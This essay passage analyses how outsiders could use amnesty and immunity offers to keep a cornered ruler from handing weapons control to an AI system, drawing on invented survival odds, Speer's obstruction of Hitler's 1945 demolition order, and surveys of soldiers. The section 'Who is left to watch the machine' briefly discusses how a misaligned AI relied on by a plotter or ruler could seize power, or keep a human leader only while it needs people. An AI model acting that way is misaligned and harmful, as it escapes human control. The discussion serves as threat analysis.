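An outsider who wants to stop a handover may need to persuade only four engineers, but outsiders usually address their offers to everyone. Trump promised immunity to all of Iran's soldiers and police, and Juan Guaidó offered an amnesty to Venezuela's soldiers and civilian officials. An offer that broad may deprive a leader of much of his army without reaching the people who would connect the AI system. He may then try the handover because fighting on has become hopeless. The denial argument's fifth premise, that the offer does not provoke something worse, would then be false.

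### Fighting on or handing over

Suppose a leader picks whichever course gives him the better chance of survival. He has a 30 per cent chance if he fights on with his officers and a 20 per cent chance if he makes a handover, so he fights on. The table shows how different departures among his officers change his choice. All the numbers are invented.

| Who leaves | Chance if he fights on | Chance if he hands over | What he does |
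|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 20% | Fights on |
| Many officers, after a general amnesty | 10% | 20% | Hands over |
| Only the specialists | 30% | 5% | Fights on |
| The specialists, and then many officers | 10% | 5% | Fights on |

The general amnesty cuts the leader's best chance of survival from 30 to 20 per cent, which would please an outsider who only wants him gone. For an outsider who fears the AI system more than the leader, it is the worst result in the table. When the specialists leave, the leader is as likely to survive as before, but he no longer has any reason to try the handover.

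The outsider should therefore offer amnesty to the specialists first, and to the rest of the army only after the specialists have left. This holds even if the outsider has little idea how the leader rates his chances. Suppose the leader's estimate of his chances with a handover could be anything from 0 to 30 per cent, all equally likely. If a general amnesty cuts his chance in battle to 10 per cent, he will choose a handover two times out of three. If the specialists have already left, and their absence cuts his estimate for a handover by three-quarters, that estimate is at most 7.5 per cent, so he fights on in every case.

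Reaching only the specialists is hard, however. A radio broadcast reaches everyone, while private approaches failed in Iraq and drew out only a handful of Iranian scientists in their first two years. A public offer to the engineers who run the missile network would also identify them to the leader, who could then lock them up.

The general amnesty would be safer if the leader also had a way out. Suppose he values exile at 25, on the scale where staying in power is worth 100. He still fights on while he has his officers. Once they have gone, fighting is worth 10 to him, a handover 20 and exile 25, so he leaves the country. But safe exile is hard to promise to the rulers with the most to answer for.

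The example assumes that a leader can switch to a handover as soon as fighting looks worse. Assad's army collapsed in less than two weeks in 2024, and a leader who started connecting an AI system on the first day of such a collapse would probably fall before his engineers had finished. A general amnesty is therefore most dangerous when the leader has prepared the handover in advance. But the amnesty may draw away the crews who fire the weapons, which would make the handover less attractive too.

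No ruler has faced this exact choice, but rulers who run short of soldiers look for substitutes. As Assad's army shrank, he relied more on Hezbollah and Iran.

### How a leader may react to the offer

The leader's reaction to the departures may do more damage than the departures themselves. Iran's rulers responded to suspected disloyalty with purges and executions. A leader who purges his engineers will probably remove some who would have refused a reckless order.

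He may also order the handover sooner. Suppose his 30 per cent chance in battle is the average of two equally likely outcomes. In a month the war will have turned in his favour, giving him a 60 per cent chance, or against him, giving him none. If a handover would give him a 35 per cent chance now or in a month, he does better to wait and order it only if the war turns against him, which gives him a 47.5 per cent chance overall (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 35). But if he expects his specialists to accept an amnesty within the month, a handover by then would give him only a 5 per cent chance. Waiting would then give him a 32.5 per cent chance (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 5), which is less than the 35 per cent from a handover today, so he orders it today.

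A leader who rates the handover at 20 waits whether or not he expects to lose his specialists. The threat of losing them hurries only a leader who already rates the machine above his army and is waiting for news from the front. An outsider may not know which kind of leader he faces. The risk is lower if the specialists leave suddenly and together, because the leader then has less time to react. An officer may need a deadline before he will act, but the leader can also use it to work out how long he has.

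An amnesty could also help the leader by drawing away the people who would have sabotaged the handover. Gaub thought that desertion had made what remained of the Syrian army more cohesive, and the same could happen in a computing centre. Suppose ten engineers know how to connect the system, any three of them can do it, and three of the ten would quietly botch the job. If the leader picks three at random, there is a 71 per cent chance that the team includes at least one who would botch it. If the amnesty draws away those three, any team he picks from the remaining seven will do as he asks. If the work needed eight people, however, the same departures would stop it.

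### Who is left to watch the machine

In a public discussion prompted by the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, one contributor argued that a person who seizes power through AI makes it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and he can't easily use people to control it because most people oppose his plans.

The contributor concluded that if the AI hands power back to the plotter, its developers have probably done well at making it follow instructions. Another participant doubted this, because a misaligned system might keep a human leader in place for as long as it needed people.

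Like a plotter, a cornered ruler has too few people to watch the AI system he relies on, and an amnesty makes this worse. The operators who leave might have noticed that the system was choosing strange targets, or might have disconnected it. The loyalists who stay can watch it too, and they don't want to lose power to it. But they would be fewer and more tired, and perhaps slower to bring a desperate leader bad news about the one thing that might save him.

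### Albert Speer and the order of March 1945

An insider who stays can sometimes obstruct an order more effectively than one who leaves. Albert Speer's obstruction of Hitler's demolition order is the best-known example. On 18 March 1945, the day before Hitler issued the order, Speer told him that the economy could last only another four to eight weeks and urged him to do everything possible to help the population survive. Under the order, as reproduced in the online archive German History in Documents and Images, the army was to destroy military installations and transport links, and the Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional bosses, were to destroy industry and supplies.

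On 29 March Speer wrote to Hitler begging him not to take "a step so destructive of the nation", and said he could go on working with the greatest energy if Hitler relented. By the end of the month Hitler had given Speer sole authority over how to implement the order, although Hitler realised that Speer would almost certainly obstruct it, according to the National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*. If Speer had fled to the Allies in mid-March, the Gauleiters, whom the museum describes as known for their fanaticism, would have kept the job of carrying out the order.

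Staying also meant that he went on serving Hitler. While pleading for the population, he proposed in a memorandum of 18 March that Germany concentrate its remaining forces on its river lines (Schwendemann 2003, *Drastic measures to defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine*). An engineer who stays to block a handover might likewise keep the leader's radars running.

Historians disagree about how much Speer did to resist the order. *Demystifying Hitler's Favorite Architect* (Seelow, Andersen and colleagues, 2018) reviews a biography by Magnus Brechtken, who spent years in the archives and concluded that Speer's supposed refusal was one of several dubious stories he spread after the war, and that he used former employees to fabricate alibis. *How Albert Speer fooled the world* (Jones, 2026) accepts that Speer disobeyed to try to save industry, but notes that nobody has independently confirmed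 his claim to have confessed this to Hitler. A 2025 article by the historian Ulrich Schlie credits Speer with trying to limit the damage, according to CASSIS (2025), a research centre at the University of Bonn.

Speer's letter of 29 March is better evidence than his memoirs because he wrote it at the time, but it proves only that he pleaded with Hitler. He was not alone in opposing the order. Many commanders ignored it, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Hitler's "Nero Order"*, though the army kept blowing up bridges. The historian Ian Kershaw, quoted by the National WWII Museum, calls the failure to carry out the order the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was waning. The men who ignored it had less to fear from him than they would have a year earlier.

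The judges at Nuremberg counted Speer's obstruction in his favour and gave him twenty years in prison. They also acknowledged that Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who ran the occupied Netherlands, had largely prevented the army from devastating the country, but sentenced him to death for his crimes. Speer's success in court also shows a risk of rewarding refusal. After a defeat nearly every insider will say he refused, and a clever one whose former employees support his story may be believed.

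### Whether soldiers would refuse

Most of the people an outsider would ask to refuse are far more junior than Speer. UMass Amherst (2025) polled 818 active-duty American service members and found that 80 per cent understood their duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even when ordered to violate them, but acting on that duty in front of a superior is much harder than understanding it in a survey.

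*When US troops refuse illegal commands* (Asia Times, 2025) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin had heard from serving troops who feared they could be liable for operations such as those in the Caribbean, where American forces had been attacking boats that the government said were smuggling drugs. A warning to the people who carry out orders is meant to use this fear.

*Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (Oberfield, 2026) tested whether a message could change what American service members said they would do under an anti-democratic president. Some remained committed to following orders, while others were open to disobeying. A pro-democracy message from members of Congress of both parties made service members more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but the same kind of message from military leaders had no effect.

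This suggests that it matters who invites soldiers to refuse, and that an elected body may be more effective than their own generals. But a foreign president or a parliament in exile has much less standing with a ruler's soldiers than Congress has with American ones. The respondents were also answering a survey, and did not risk being shot for their answers.

Elected politicians can also get into trouble for sending such a message. In November 2025, a group of American lawmakers, all military or intelligence veterans, took part in a video telling service members to refuse unlawful orders. According to *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, a fact sheet from POGO, a group that monitors the US government, the president accused them of sedition and the Defense Department announced an investigation of one senator.

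### Rewarding people who stay and refuse

An outsider can answer much of the backfire objection by promising immunity to specialists who stay at their posts and do not carry out the handover. They would still be there to watch the system, and no departures would alarm the leader.

Staying may also be better for an engineer who gives his leader a 30 per cent chance of survival. As before, safety is worth 60 to him, loyalty to a surviving leader is worth 100 and capture is worth minus 100. He has a 70 per cent chance of escaping by a guarded route. He thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the opposition will keep its promise if the leader falls, and it cannot keep it otherwise. If he obeys and the leader falls, there is a 40 per cent chance that the victors will punish him as severely as the leader would have.

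| What he does | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 | 2 |
| Tries to leave | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 | −6.5 |
| Stays and quietly refuses, with a 20 per cent chance of discovery | 0.8 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 60) − 0.2 × 100 | 30.9 |

Quiet refusal does so well because an engineer who isn't caught keeps his place if the leader survives. With the opposition's promise, it beats obeying as long as the chance of discovery is below about 38 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent without the promise. An engineer who refuses openly is almost certain to be caught, so on these numbers he would obey. The leader could raise the chance of discovery by using the AI system to check his engineers' work.

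Quiet refusal can also be dangerous. An engineer who deliberately botches the link to a missile battery may cause it to fire at the wrong target instead of disabling it, so outsiders should ask for delay rather than sabotage. It is also hard to tell afterwards who refused and who was just slow.

The outsider could avoid judging individuals by promising immunity to a ministry's whole technical staff if nobody connects the AI system to weapons. Inspectors could check that fairly easily after the war, and every engineer would have a reason to want his colleagues to refuse. People who did nothing to prevent the handover would also get immunity, but an outsider who cares only about preventing it could accept that.

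A country with independent courts could pass a law, before any crisis, to protect people who refuse orders. Maurer (2025), in an article on American civil-military relations, considers a duty to defy under a "limited safe harbor statute", a law that shields people from liability if they meet stated conditions. An engineer could read such a law in advance and would not have to guess whether an opposition movement would win, though he would have to guess whether the courts would still be independent when he needed them.
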